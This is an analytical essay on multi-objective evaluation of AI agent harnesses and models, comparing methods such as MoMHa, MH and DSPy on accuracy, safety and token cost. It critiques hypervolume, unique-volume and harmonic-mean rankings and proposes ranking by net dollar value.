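The tests covered 17 domains: seven sets of synthetic tasks, seven public benchmarks and three sets of safety questions. Each domain had 50 examples for the search and 50 for the final test. The search used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the finished harnesses then ran unchanged on 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families.

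The closest rival, MH, also rewrites the whole harness but optimises only accuracy. MoMHa scored 0.539 to MH's 0.478 on accuracy in the synthetic tasks, and 0.781 to 0.569 on safety. The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on matched harmless ones. A harness that refused everything or nothing would score 0.5, so MH did only slightly better than that. The average also doesn't show which kind of error a harness makes.

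Another rival, DSPy, which tunes prompts but leaves the rest of the harness alone, shows a tradeoff. It was slightly more accurate than MoMHa (0.542) but used 2,229 tokens per example to MoMHa's 672, or about 520,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. The test set has only 350 examples, 50 in each of seven domains, so the accuracy difference is about one answer and could easily be due to chance.

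Mukherjee and Tanjim also compare 15 harness variants by hypervolume on accuracy, safety and token efficiency. MoMHa has the highest, 0.481, and MH has 0.362. If each scale runs from 0 to 1 and the reference point is 0, these hypervolumes can't have been calculated from a single average result per variant. MoMHa's average accuracy times its average safety is only 0.421, and multiplying by token efficiency can't raise that.

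Hypervolume normally measures a set of compromises that someone can choose from. If a variant's points are its results with the 12 target models, its hypervolume measures what a buyer could get by keeping the harness fixed and choosing the model. Those options differ mostly because the models differ, and the harness didn't create them.

This reading can favour the wrong harness for someone who already has a model. Suppose harness P scores (0.9, 0.9) with one model and (0.1, 0.1) with two others, while harness Q scores (0.8, 0.8) with all three. Measured from (0, 0), P's hypervolume is 0.81 and Q's is 0.64. P is better for a buyer who can pick any model, but Q is far better for a company committed to either of the other two, which needs results for each model. Mukherjee and Tanjim report that MoMHa had the best combined score with eight of the 12 models, DSPy with three, and GEPA, another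 prompt-tuning method, with one.

They add that MH contributes no unique volume "once safety and efficiency are added as axes", meaning that the other variants together cover its whole region. The added axes are probably not the cause. If another variant matches or beats each of MH's results on all three objectives, it also does so on accuracy alone. The exception is when an MH result is at or below the reference point on one of the new objectives, because that result then encloses no volume.

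Like any hypervolume contribution, unique volume depends on what else is in the comparison, so it is a poor measure of how good a variant is. Two identical harnesses at (0.8, 0.8) each have zero unique volume, while a third at (0.1, 0.9) has 0.01. Mukherjee and Tanjim's study includes several altered versions of MoMHa, such as one without its safety instructions and one that optimises accuracy before tokens. Versions that perform almost alike can reduce one another's unique volume even when all of them are useful.

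### One ranking or a plot

Many buyers want a ranking because a frontier may include a dozen models without showing how to choose between them. Differences too small to matter can also determine whether a model is on the frontier, and confirming that it is from human votes can take millions of comparisons.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, make the case for one number. They tested 53 models on basic arithmetic and similar tasks and combined accuracy A with token efficiency E in a harmonic mean:

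score = 2AE / (A + E), where E = 1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

Here T is a model's average number of output tokens, and T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest averages in the study. The study uses the harmonic mean because it gives a low score when either accuracy or efficiency is low. A model with 90% accuracy and 10% efficiency scores only 0.18, while one with 60% on both scores 0.60. If the token range is fixed, a model never scores higher than one that dominates it.

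Sometimes the score and the frontier lead to the same decision. Phi-4 was 78.9% accurate with 379 tokens on average, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus was 69.5% accurate with 6,781, so a buyer can reject Phi-4-reasoning-plus on either basis. But Qwen3-14B was 86.5% accurate with 3,608 tokens, so neither it nor Phi-4 dominates the other. Phi-4 has the higher score, 0.863 versus 0.727, but that settles the choice only for buyers who would weigh tokens against accuracy as the formula does.

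That view also depends on which models are in the pool. Applying the formula to these averages, with token counts running from 0 to 8,000, gives Phi-4 a score of 0.86 and Qwen3-14B a score of 0.67. If a model that averaged 40,000 tokens joined the study, Phi-4 would score 0.88 and Qwen3-14B 0.89. Adding one very verbose model could therefore reverse their order, although it couldn't change which of them dominates the other.

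Ranking models by net value in dollars avoids this problem. If a correct answer is worth v dollars, a model's net value per request is v × accuracy − cost, which doesn't change when another model is added to the list. The publisher still has to choose v, and buyers will disagree about it, so a plot with a table of scores and costs seems more useful than any single ranking. Readers can then apply their own v or their own limit on the cost of a request. A list of scores is enough for someone who only wants to know the best result so far, provided it includes the setup used.
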